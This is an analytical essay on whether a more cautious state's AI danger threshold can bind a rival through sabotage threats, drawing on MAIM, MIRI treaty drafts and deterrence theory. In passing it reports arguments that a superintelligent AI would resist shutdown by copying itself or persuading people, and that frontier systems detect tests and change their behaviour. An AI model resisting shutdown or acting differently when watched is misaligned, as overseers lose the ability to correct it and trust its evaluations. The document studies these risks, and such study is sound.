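# Whether the More Cautious State's AI Danger Threshold Binds Its Rival

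## What an AI danger threshold is and how one state could enforce its own

An AI danger threshold is the level of AI capability at which a state judges further development too dangerous, whoever does it. China and the United States, the two leading countries in AI, could set different thresholds even if they looked at the same systems, because they could disagree about how much further anyone can safely go towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. No higher authority could settle the disagreement.

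Suppose that AI capability runs along a single scale from 1 to 10, and that two rival states are both at level 3. State A, the more cautious one, would stop at level 4, while State B would continue to level 8. If each follows its own judgement, A stops at 4 and B carries on alone to 8. Level 8 is then the binding line, the capability level that neither state in fact crosses. A now faces systems it thought too dangerous to build. It can accept this, try to keep up with B despite its fears, or try to stop B.

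To stop B, A would have to take preventive action, meaning sabotage, cyberattack or military force intended to halt a rival's AI project before the feared danger arrives. The level at which A would do this is its action threshold. It usually lies above the danger threshold because acting has drawbacks for A, including possible retaliation by B. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) relies on the gap between the two thresholds when it considers whether the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by showing that it will not build AI able to overpower its rivals. Those rivals might hold back if they became slightly more confident of this, even if they were still afraid.

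An example with invented numbers shows how the two thresholds can differ. Suppose A counts a catastrophe as a harm of 100, and puts the chance of one at 5 per cent if a project goes past level 4, 10 per cent past level 5, 20 per cent past level 6 and 30 per cent past level 7. The expected harm of going past level 4 is then 5, which may already be more than A hopes to gain, in which case A would stop its own project there. Now suppose preventive action against a rival would do A a harm of 12, through retaliation and lost trade, and would succeed half the time. Acting would reduce the expected harm from a catastrophe by 2.5 at level 4, 5 at level 5, 10 at level 6 and 15 at level 7, so it would be worthwhile only at level 7. If A had a cyberweapon that never failed, these reductions would double and acting would be worthwhile at level 6. A's action threshold would fall from 7 to 6 even though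 its estimate of the danger had not changed.

This matters for what a threat can achieve. A red line is a limit that a state announces together with the response that crossing it will bring. A may announce a red line at 4 while it is ready to act only at 7. If B takes the announcement at its word, development stops at 4. If B works out where A would really act, it can go on to somewhere just short of 7, and A's threat has bought less than A wanted. (B may also doubt that A would act at all, above all if B has nuclear weapons.)

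A single scale is a simplification. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed sabotage threats as a form of AI deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe the frontier of AI ability as jagged. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter r in "strawberry". The paper recommends that governments watch particular abilities instead of one general level, and is most concerned with highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research that runs without people. It calls the last of these an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AI systems designs its own successors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that even a tenfold speed-up would squeeze a decade of AI development into a year. Level 4 in the example is best pictured as an event of this kind, which both states could name and look for, and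 not as a test score.

Any such point depends on how likely a state thinks a disaster is and how large a chance of it the state thinks is worth taking. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable. Compton's limit was three in a million. The calculated risk was lower, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. So A and B could agree on the odds of disaster and still have thresholds four levels apart, because B is more concerned about falling behind.

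### Two fears behind a threshold

The danger A has in mind could be loss of control or domination. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer stop it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes such systems as substantially autonomous, with objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. In domination, B's system works as B wishes, and B uses it to subdue everyone else. Strategists use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could neutralise its opponents' defences with little loss to itself.

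Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that arms races have always carried the risk that a rival pulls ahead. The new risk, they say, is that an AI system rather than any state ends up dominant. If B builds a system it can control, only A has reason to worry, but a system B cannot control endangers the citizens of both states, probably B's first.

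Whether the builder can keep control is the point on which expert opinion divides. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort forecasts into schools. One expects the first state to reach superintelligence to dominate the rest, another expects humanity to lose control of it, and they largely agree about how fast and how far the technology will go. They part over whether anyone will find a reliable method of control in time. (A third school expects AI to replace much human labour without upending the balance of power, and would see little in either fear.)

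People can hold opposite views on that question in good faith. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. The optimists among them argue that operators can oversee AI systems and switch them off, that defensive AI will be at least as clever as any AI that attacks, and that intelligence in itself is harmless so long as people limit a system's autonomy. Rendall and colleagues consider the off-switch argument a fallacy, since a superintelligent system would have a strong incentive to prevent its own shutdown and could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people not to switch it off. But they also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, while the majority thought it less likely than that.

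The two sides also cannot settle the question by experiment. Rendall and colleagues note that current frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour, so a good result is weaker evidence than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues see no safe way to run repeated large-scale trials of the later stages of an intelligence recursion, because a failed trial could itself be the disaster. A government can therefore accept the optimists' view without ignoring any clear measurement. When B says that level 6 is safe and A says that it is not, both may be sincere.

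A complaint about domination doesn't get the same benefit of the doubt. When A asks B to stop because B would otherwise be able to dominate it, A is asking B to give up an advantage so that A can keep its own position. Even if A's fear is real and well founded, B gains nothing from restraint except A's goodwill. A warning about loss of control at least gives B a reason of its own to listen. A state that fears only domination also has no danger threshold in the strict sense, because it objects to B having level 6 but would be glad to have level 6 itself.

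Real governments will usually fear both domination by a rival and loss of control over AI, which makes an honest warning hard to pick out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that either fear could lead a state to sabotage a rival's project or threaten to. B sees the same broken data centre whichever fear was the motive, so it may settle on a pretext reading, the belief that a rival's talk of danger hides an aim to hold one's country back. The two fears also need different remedies. The same paper argues that even if the United States and China could somehow credibly promise each other never to seek a decisive advantage, they might still rush recklessly to superintelligence for economic reasons. Such a promise would ease the fear of domination but would not reduce the danger of losing control.

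### Threats and the promises inside them

The vocabulary for A's options comes largely from the Cold War, and much of it from "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, such as "Train a level-5 system and we will disable your data centre." Compellence, Schelling's term, is a threat meant to make someone act or stop what they are doing, such as "Shut down your level-5 system by Friday or we will disable it." In Schelling's example, a driver who parks across the road can wait, because the other driver must decide whether to crash. Driving at a parked car to make it move is harder, because the driver making the threat must start the car moving and leave the other driver enough time to get out of the way.

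Demands to limit AI development can involve either deterrence or compellence. While both states are at level 3, A can set its threshold at level 4 and ask B only to refrain from reaching it. Once B has reached level 5, A is asking it to switch off something that B has spent money on and perhaps come to depend on. Schelling observed that a threat against an activity already under way becomes more like compellence, so it needs a deadline and must specify how much of the activity has to stop. "All of it" is clear enough for a discrete act such as a spy flight, but it can be ambiguous for an activity that is complex, ill defined and hard to observe, such as subversion. AI research is more like subversion in this respect, so a state that intends to enforce a low threshold has good reason to announce it early.

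A can threaten to respond by denial or by punishment. In denial, A makes the project itself fail, for example by corrupting the training run, so that B's spending is wasted. In punishment, A leaves the project alone and harms B in some other way, such as closing its ports to B's ships until the work ends. Denial does not depend in the same way on how B weighs the harm against the benefits of the project. If B would accept any harm to reach level 8, punishment will not stop it, but B still cannot use a system that never finishes training.

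Either kind of threat also has to include an assurance that A will leave B alone if B complies: "Stay below level 5 and we will not touch your data centres." In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only because it implies that the speaker won't shoot if the other man stops. Schelling warns that a target who expects an attack whatever he does has all the more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it sooner. Deterrence makes the assurance easier to believe, because each day without an attack is evidence that A is keeping it. Under compellence, B has to give something up first and then trust that A will not make a second demand, such as asking for level 3 next year after B abandons level 5 today.

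The main attempt to apply these ideas to AI is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), put forward in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their argument, as summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, is that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control and endanger everybody. Both outcomes harm its rivals, so they have a motive to threaten sabotage beforehand, and the threat alone might be enough to deter it. The possible responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to hostilities that reach beyond AI. Most of these are denial, and only the last,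 which includes threats against other assets, is plainly punishment. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of the position that the leading states are already in, which careful policy could make stable, and say that they are not advocating attacks.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could strike first without being ruined in return. But everyone in Moscow and Washington accepted that hydrogen bombs destroy cities. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who asks whether MAD would have worked if decision-makers within countries had held vastly different ideas of how destructive nuclear weapons were. He was writing about disagreement within governments, but the same problem arises between states when A is at level 4 and B is at level 8.

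### Three answers

On one view, development halts at or near the lower threshold. B may think level 6 is perfectly safe, but it cannot get there if A will wreck the project on the way, and a project that A is sure to wreck is not worth starting. B's own beliefs about AI then hardly matter, as long as B believes A will act. The binding limit lies somewhere between the level A fears and the level at which A would act, and those two levels move closer together as A's means of sabotage grow stronger.

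Others expect the threat to backfire. Because B sees no danger at level 5, they expect it to attribute A's demand to the rivalry between the two states. B would then hide and harden its data centres and speed up development, since a finished system might protect it from A. Development could reach level 8 sooner than if A had said nothing, and with less care. B might even continue past the point where it would once have stopped voluntarily.

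The remaining answer is that the less fearful state, B, decides, simply because one state's caution does nothing to slow the other. A can stop at 4 while B goes past it, or drop its own limit and follow. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this situation mathematically, and in its model a player who waits does not change the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

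## The case that the lower threshold governs both states

A's caution can slow B if A is able and willing to wreck what B builds. Hendrycks and colleagues base MAIM on that possibility. They argue that a project can expect sabotage if any rival finds its risk unacceptable, so the lower threshold governs both states. In their view, even if most other governments agree with B that the project is safe, it still fails if one capable state disagrees. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, write that superintelligence projects face disruption "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats".

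The argument starts from A's fear that B, or an AI system B cannot control, will threaten its survival. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a loss of control would also affect B's allies, so even they would have cause for alarm if B began an intelligence recursion. The argument then assumes that A will attack rather than wait, because nothing B promises beforehand can bind it afterwards. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. Finally, the argument requires B to foresee the attack and stop short of whatever would provoke it.

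In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates the probability of each step. The paper casts the United States as the builder and China as the state that attacks, though the logic would be the same with the roles swapped. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance of a slowdown, which might last only six months. At that probability, the threat is unreliable but still risky to ignore. Delaney treats whether the line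 would hold for years as a separate question, and thinks the answer depends on whether each side could verify what the other was doing.

For the lower threshold to govern both states, A has to respect it too. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably also limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. But a worried state does not always stop. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a table of payoffs to describe the view they oppose, that countries should race. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. (Only the order of the numbers matters.) On those payoffs, A should race however cautious it would like to be, because if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The power to sabotage B removes the outcome worth 0, since A can then hold back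 without letting B get ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) reaches a related result with a formal model of rival superpowers, in which a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest under certain conditions.

### Who would enforce the line

The idea that frightened states should stop others' AI projects by force is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI, and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) defends the proposal. Yudkowsky argues that for a ban to hold without the use of force, the great powers must convince everyone else that their terror of superintelligence outweighs their reluctance to use military force.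 He imagines North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, building an unmonitored data centre out of stolen chips. Whatever North Korea thinks about the dangers of AI, he argues, the United States and China should warn that they will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, and should do so if diplomacy fails, even though North Korea might respond with a nuclear weapon.

In that example the two leading powers already agree, and the state with the higher threshold is a weaker third party. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by two MIRI researchers, comes closer to the case of A and B. In its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario there is no treaty, and fear of interference alone keeps every party's AI at a low level. This works only if states can detect and stop a forbidden project within its breakout time, the time a country needs to secretly pass the permitted level. States could lengthen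 breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They would also need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough to let rival governments monitor and sabotage projects. The two researchers are unsure how stable such a world would be, rate its risk of war as high, and would much prefer an agreed halt.

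*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, limits training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It would ban runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Within that range, the more cautious country's danger threshold would legally bind both, because either country could refuse a run.

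The draft's enforcement article goes further by allowing a single member to act on credible evidence that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules. That member may respond with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes as a last resort. The treaty's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, reviews the action afterwards. Either country could therefore strike a suspicious site without the other's consent, although a surprise inspection would need the consent of both. The drafters want the threat to apply even to governments that expect superintelligence to be beneficial, as B does. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance between former enemies who face a common threat, and considers this a better comparison than the usual one with nuclear non-proliferation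 treaties.

Countries that cannot build frontier AI might also try to enforce a threshold on the superpowers. Advocates of a middle-power coalition propose that it take effect once its members represent a fifth of the world's GDP and a fifth of its population. Members would restrict trade with outsiders in AI chips, software and services, and would increase penalties with each further step towards superintelligence, up to complete economic isolation. They would treat the most dangerous research as grounds for self-defence. They would respond together so that no member faced retaliation alone. Advocates hope that each superpower would eventually see more advantage in joining the coalition against the other than in staying outside it.

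Forethought, a research organisation, gives liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and thinks these countries should help the United States beat China and use America's need for them as leverage. The right choice for a middle power depends on which danger it fears, because an alliance with the winner offers some protection against domination by the loser but none against an AI system the winner cannot control.

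### When the more cautious state acts

A general formula, again with invented numbers, can show what sets the distance between A's danger threshold and its action threshold. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B's project ends in catastrophe, L the loss A would suffer in one, s the chance that preventive action works, and K the cost of that action to A. A acts when

s × p × L > K

If s = 0.5, L = 1000 and K = 100, A gains by acting against B once it puts the chance of catastrophe above 20 per cent. If a project of A's own would be worth 50 to it, A would stop that project once p × L passed 50, which happens at 5 per cent. Suppose A's estimate reaches 5 per cent at level 4 and 20 per cent at level 6. A then halts its own work at level 4 but enforces a limit on B only at level 6.

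If A feared a catastrophe more, both of its thresholds would fall, but the ratio between them would stay the same. A stops its own project at a probability of 50/L and attacks B's at K/(s × L), so L cancels out and the ratio is 4 on these numbers. If A counted the loss as 10,000, for example, it would stop its own project at 0.5 per cent and attack B's at 2 per cent. Only a lower K or a more reliable attack can reduce the ratio. At K = 25 and L = 1,000, both thresholds are 5 per cent.

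Below that cost, A's danger threshold for sabotaging B's project is lower than its threshold for stopping its own. If a cyberweapon cost A only 10 to use, A would sabotage B's project at any danger above 2 per cent but continue its own at up to 5 per cent. This is consistent, because A shares the danger of B's project but gets none of the benefit. B, however, would be unlikely to see it as a principled concern for safety.

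At the other extreme, with K = 500 the estimate would have to exceed 100 per cent, so A never acts and B goes to level 8. Several of the enforcement proposals can be read as ways to avoid this outcome. If five states each stood to lose 1000 and shared the burden equally, K would be 100 for each, and each would again be ready to act above 20 per cent. Under the MIRI draft, members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, which also reduces K. Yudkowsky's argument concerns L instead. A government that counts human extinction as a loss of 10,000 would act at 10 per cent even with K at 500.

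The inequality assumes that a successful attack removes the danger altogether. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis expects sabotage mainly to cause delay, since developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved copy. If the delay averted only half of the danger, A's action threshold would double to 40 per cent. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at the gathering of chips into large data centres, where other states could more easily see a violation and stop it. This earlier line would also temporarily rule out some useful AI that nobody fears.

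### When the less fearful state gives way

Whether B respects the line depends on what B expects. Let q be the chance, in B's eyes, that A will attack, G the gain to B from a finished project, and H whatever harm A would do beyond wrecking the project. B crosses the line when

(1 − q × s) × G − q × H > 0

The first part is B's gain multiplied by the chance that the project survives, and the second is the punishment B expects. With G = 100 and s = 0.5 again, if H is 150, the left side is 100 − 200q, so B holds back once it puts the chance of an attack above one half. If H is 50, the left side is 100 − 100q, which is positive unless an attack is certain, when it is zero, so holding back is never strictly better than trying.

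Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, raise an objection that amounts to setting H at zero. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state loses "essentially the same" by halting a project as by suffering an attack on it, because the project is gone either way. B might as well try, since in the model it still expects to gain 50 even if it is certain that A will attack.

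But this leaves out what B spends before the attack. If B has to spend 60 first, its expected profit without any punishment is 40 − 50q, so B holds back once q passes 0.8. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that B would have to pay to harden its project against sabotage, leaving less for research. They also argue that a threat against one especially dangerous method, such as an intelligence recursion, could steer B towards a safer one. Denial works much better when B has a valuable alternative that A would tolerate. If that alternative is a slower project worth 70 to B, B prefers it once q passes 0.6, again without any punishment.

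The harder problem is how much B could gain. When B puts the chance of attack at one half, the punishment, H, has to be at least one and a half times its gain, G. If B believes that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, and G is therefore 1000, H must be at least 1500. MIRI reaches the same conclusion qualitatively, arguing that delay alone will not deter a state that thinks it is competing for world supremacy. The threat would therefore have to extend to targets outside AI, which would increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation.

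That risk also affects A's own decision. If raising H from 50 to 150 doubles K from 100 to 200, A's action threshold rises from 20 to 40 per cent. A's threat is then more frightening, but A is less ready to carry it out. However, Abecassis notes that governments are often averse to risk. A leadership that sees a high chance of losing an enormous investment may hold back even when the expected gain is positive.

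B's own opinion about the dangers of AI affects only G, which is smaller if B thinks the project might harm its own people. Large enough values of q and H can outweigh any finite G, which is how the lower threshold can govern a state that does not share it. The formula sets the value of holding back at zero, but if B fears an attack even when it complies, holding back is worth less than zero and B is more likely to cross the threshold.

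B's uncertainty about A's action threshold can help A. Suppose B thinks the threshold is equally likely to be 5, 6 or 7. Going past level 5 then carries a one-in-three chance of attack, and going past level 6 a two-in-three chance. With H at 150, B will go past 5 and stop at 6. With H at 450, B will accept at most a one-in-five chance of attack, so it stops at 5, although A would have tolerated 6. A has recovered part of the gap between its two thresholds by leaving B to guess.

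Hendrycks and Khoja defend ambiguity of this kind. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems keen to find out how destructive it would have to be. The danger for A is that B advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Delaney thinks the United States could do this by gradually enlarging its computing capacity and its training runs, so that no single step prompts China to intervene.

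### When several states can act

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a general problem they call the unilateralist's curse. Several people can each take a step that will affect them all, and each honestly judges whether it would do more good than harm. If one person is enough to take the step, it happens whenever the most optimistic member of the group favours it. The larger the group, the more likely that somebody's estimate is badly wrong, and the step may go ahead even though most members rightly oppose it.

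Any one state can build dangerous AI alone, so the most optimistic state decides for everyone. Once sabotage is possible, a single state can also stop the building, and the decision passes to the most fearful state. Preventive action therefore reverses the unilateralist's curse, replacing a bias towards building too much with a bias towards building too little.

The strength of the new bias depends on how many states can act. Suppose each state's action threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 10, independently of the others. With one state able to act, the expected line is 7. With n states, the expected value of the lowest threshold is 4 + 6/(n + 1), which gives 6 for two states and 5 for five. Going from one state to five therefore lowers the expected line by two levels, even though the states are no more fearful on average and nobody has learned anything new about AI.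 If all five were trying to estimate the same point of danger, the average of their thresholds, about 7, would usually be a better estimate than the lowest, about 5, which is the one they would enforce.

The states with a motive for sabotage may outnumber the leading AI powers. Delaney thinks Russia could have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it has no other way to compete. A coalition of middle powers would add only one more actor if it always acted as a body, but it would add every member if each could claim self-defence on its own judgement.

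Legal rules can limit this effect. The MIRI draft lets any member strike, but only with evidence that someone has breached written limits, so members would disagree more about what a rival was doing than about how dangerous AI is. Yudkowsky wants force to come from a short list of known sources whose rules everyone can learn, which would also keep the number of states involved small. States' thresholds are correlated because governments read much of the same research, and the more their estimates move together, the less the number of states matters.

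Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that anyone who is alone in wanting to act should treat that as evidence that they are wrong. For A, this would mean raising its action threshold if no other capable state shared its alarm. A could answer that the others are quiet because they expect to profit from B's project or fear B.

### If the most fearful state is wrong

The argument holds even if A is wrong about the danger. If A trusts a poor forecast or misreads its intelligence, it could hold back a technology that would have cured diseases and made most people richer, and B could only try to persuade A to reconsider.

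Defenders of a low threshold reply that mistakes on the side of caution are easier to undo. States can raise a threshold that proves too low, but Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a loss of control cannot be reversed. Yudkowsky argues that engineers normally learn to build safely by trying, failing and trying again, but a superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again.

The reply is strong if states can learn more by waiting. Suppose that crossing the line brings the world a gain of 100 if it proves safe and a loss of 1000 if it does not. If the choice were final, stopping would be better only when the chance of disaster was above about 9 per cent. If states can instead wait, learn whether crossing is safe, and cross later for a gain of 80 if it is, waiting is better whenever that chance is above about 2 per cent. A's estimate could therefore be several times too high and the pause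 would still have been worthwhile.

But the two sides may not learn the truth by waiting, because it is hard to test safely for loss of control. The MIRI draft provides for evaluations of the smaller models it permits and for a review conference every three years. Lasting changes to its limits, however, need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block them indefinitely. Delay also does some permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients whom an earlier cure would have saved.

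Enforcement may be harder to reverse than the pause itself. If holding B to the threshold brings a 3 per cent chance of a war as bad as the catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe is above about 5 per cent, rather than 2. Reversibility is therefore a better argument for a threshold that A can enforce by threats alone than for one that A has to enforce by bombing data centres.

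## The case that threats will look like containment and speed up the race

A's threat could bring about the development it is meant to prevent, even if A never carries it out. Suppose A announces that it will sabotage any project that goes past level 5, because a system beyond that point might escape human control. B's scientists have studied the question and think level 6 is safe, so B looks for another reason for A's objection. A may be sincerely mistaken, but it also gains if B stays behind, and a safety warning would be a respectable pretext for keeping B there.

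Some invented numbers show how much B's view of the danger matters. Before the announcement, B thinks it equally likely that A is frightened of AI and that A is bent on containment, meaning that it wants to limit B's power whatever B does. A state bent on containment would almost certainly object to level 6, say with a 95 per cent chance. Because B thinks level 6 is safe, it gives a merely frightened state only a 20 per cent chance of objecting so early. When A objects, B should raise its estimate that A is bent on containment from 50 to 83 per cent (0.95 divided by 1.15). B has reasoned correctly from what it believes. If B had shared A's fears and expected a frightened state to be as likely to object as one bent on containment, its estimate would have stayed at 50 per cent.

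A may not notice that this has happened. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders know other governments' intentions are hard to read but generally believe that their own are clear. According to his earlier article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a government that considers its own measures plainly defensive sees no legitimate reason for anyone to complain about them, so it concludes that "objection proves that the other is aggressive". At a Senate hearing on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with Senator Tom Connally that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Connally compared it to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. A could reason in the same way that its red line harms only states that want to build something dangerous, and treat B's anger as proof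 that B is one of them.

Other countries may not see A as it sees itself either. In 1907 and 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt portrayed America's dispute with Japan as tense, hoping that Britain would restrain the Japanese. According to Jervis, the British decided instead that Washington needed a warning. If A describes B's project as an emergency, governments that share B's view of AI could likewise conclude that A is the one to worry about.

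### The deterrence model and the spiral model

People who expect A's threat to work and people who expect it to backfire often have different views of how wars start. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, describes two such views. In the deterrence model, which is modeled on the Second World War, the main danger is an aggressive state that underestimates how willing others are to fight. That state sees concessions as weakness, so firmness is the safer policy. In the spiral model, which is modeled on the First World War, two states could settle their differences, but each exaggerates the other's hostility and relies on threats that confirm the other's fears. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, adds that a state in a spiral tends to assume its first punishment was too mild, so it punishes harder and meets more resistance.

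In an AI spiral, both governments believe at each step that they are only responding to the other. A might threaten to sabotage level-6 projects, and B might then move its best chips to a secret site. A takes the secrecy as evidence that B is seeking dominance and corrupts one of B's training runs. B then puts the project under military control and tells its researchers to hurry.

Jervis argues that the dispute over the two models is about the adversary's intentions. If B wants to dominate A, holding back the threat gives B time to prepare. If B wants economic growth and protection from its neighbours, the threat may create a hostile race that would not otherwise have happened. He also warns against treating any rise in tension as proof of the spiral model. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats in the 1930s, but mainly because their aims were incompatible. Japan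 would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than allow that dominance. So if B sped up after A's threat, that alone would not show that the threat caused it.

Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, which somewhat favours the spiral model. One of his examples is the Korean War. As American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950, Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he assumed the Chinese knew they were safe. When China did intervene, American leaders could explain it only by unremitting Chinese hostility.

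The spiral model fits A and B well in one respect, because a spiral can start without either of them being aggressive. Its usual remedy, conciliation, fits less well. Friendlier relations might persuade B that A's fear is sincere, but they would not show that the fear is justified, so B could still go on to level 8. If A is right about the danger, B's friendliness would not make the resulting catastrophe any less severe.

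### Why B might defy a threat it believes

A's threat includes a promise to leave B alone if B complies, and B may doubt the promise without doubting the threat. Suppose again that a finished project is worth 100 to B, that A's punishment would cost B 150, and that an attack would wreck the project half the time. If B puts the chance of an attack at 80 per cent, crossing the line is worth

(1 − 0.8 × 0.5) × 100 − 0.8 × 150 = −60

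and B stays below the line if complying costs it nothing. Now let r be the chance, in B's eyes, that A will attack even if B complies. B would then have no forbidden project to lose but would still suffer the punishment, so complying is worth −150 × r. Once r passes 0.4, complying is worse than crossing, and B crosses although it believes the threat as firmly as before.

B's suspicion of A's motives can be enough to make this difference. Suppose B expects that a frightened A would keep its promise and that an A bent on containment would break it half the time. If B thinks the two equally likely, r is 0.25. If A's objection then raises B's estimate that A is bent on containment to 83 per cent, r rises to 0.41, and B no longer obeys as it would have before the announcement.

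Still, B could believe that A is hostile and comply anyway. If A wants to hold B back, it gets what it wants when B stops, and attacking after that would bring A some harm for little gain. Seeing A's threat as a pretext leads B to defy it only if B also thinks that A would keep making demands. The harm B expects from complying could also come from a further demand instead of an attack. If B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that complying will bring a second demand, and that this would reduce its payoff by 75, complying is again worth −60.

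Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), a study of why threats fail, describes several good reasons for a state to expect punishment even after it complies. The threatening state may be negotiating only to cover an attack it has already decided on, as Japan did in 1941, or it may want to make an example of someone. When Cambodia seized the American ship Mayaguez in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew had been released, as a lesson to other would-be hostage-takers.

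A's promise may also fail even if A means it. Rivals usually have several disputes, and if A already restricts B's trade over human rights or a border, giving up level 6 may bring B no relief. Pauly recounts how the United States agreed in August 2023 to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in return for five detainees. Iran released them in September, but before it could use any of the money, Hamas attacked Israel and the United States had the money frozen again. A dispute over AI that lasted for years would leave plenty of time for other events to undo A's promise in a similar way.

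A also cannot promise that other states will leave B alone. Suppose five states are able to sabotage B, and B thinks each has a 90 per cent chance of leaving it alone if it complies. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 41 per cent. With the chance of attack for crossing the threshold still at 80 per cent, that is just enough to make B cross, even though no single state looks very threatening. Adding more enforcers lowers the level at which at least one would act, but it also makes compliance less safe.

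To comply, B might also have to show that it has stopped at level 5 by revealing where its data centres are and what its models can do. A could use that information to plan an attack, or could conclude from it that B had been further ahead than it admitted. B may also lose a means of defence by complying. Pauly gives the example of Czechoslovakia, which surrendered its border fortifications along with the Sudetenland in 1938. If a level-6 system would have helped B defend its networks, B will find A's next threat harder to resist.

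Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the tendency of actions that make a state's threat more believable to make its promise not to attack a compliant rival less believable. Suppose B first puts the chance of attack at 60 per cent if it crosses the threshold and 10 per cent if it complies. Crossing is worth −20 and complying −15, so B complies. A then builds more cyberweapons and announces that its generals may use them without further approval. If B now puts the two chances at 80 and 45 per cent, crossing is worth −60 and complying −67.5, so B crosses.

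This does not mean that stronger threats usually fail. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested how 1,028 Americans responded to an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The scenarios varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threat more believable and its promise of restraint less believable, but the effect on the promise was only about half as large. Overall, they became less willing to resist. A record of keeping the bargain made them about 13 per cent less willing to resist, without weakening the threat.

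On that evidence, A usually does better to be strong than weak, and better still to have a record of restraint as well. But respondents on average thought China "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so greater strength could still make the threat more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest that when a threat is already highly believable, more power might add little to it while making the promise significantly less believable. The respondents were also ordinary citizens judging a dispute about islands. Giving up a few islands would not leave the United States much weaker in the next crisis, but B might think that giving up advanced AI would leave it much weaker.

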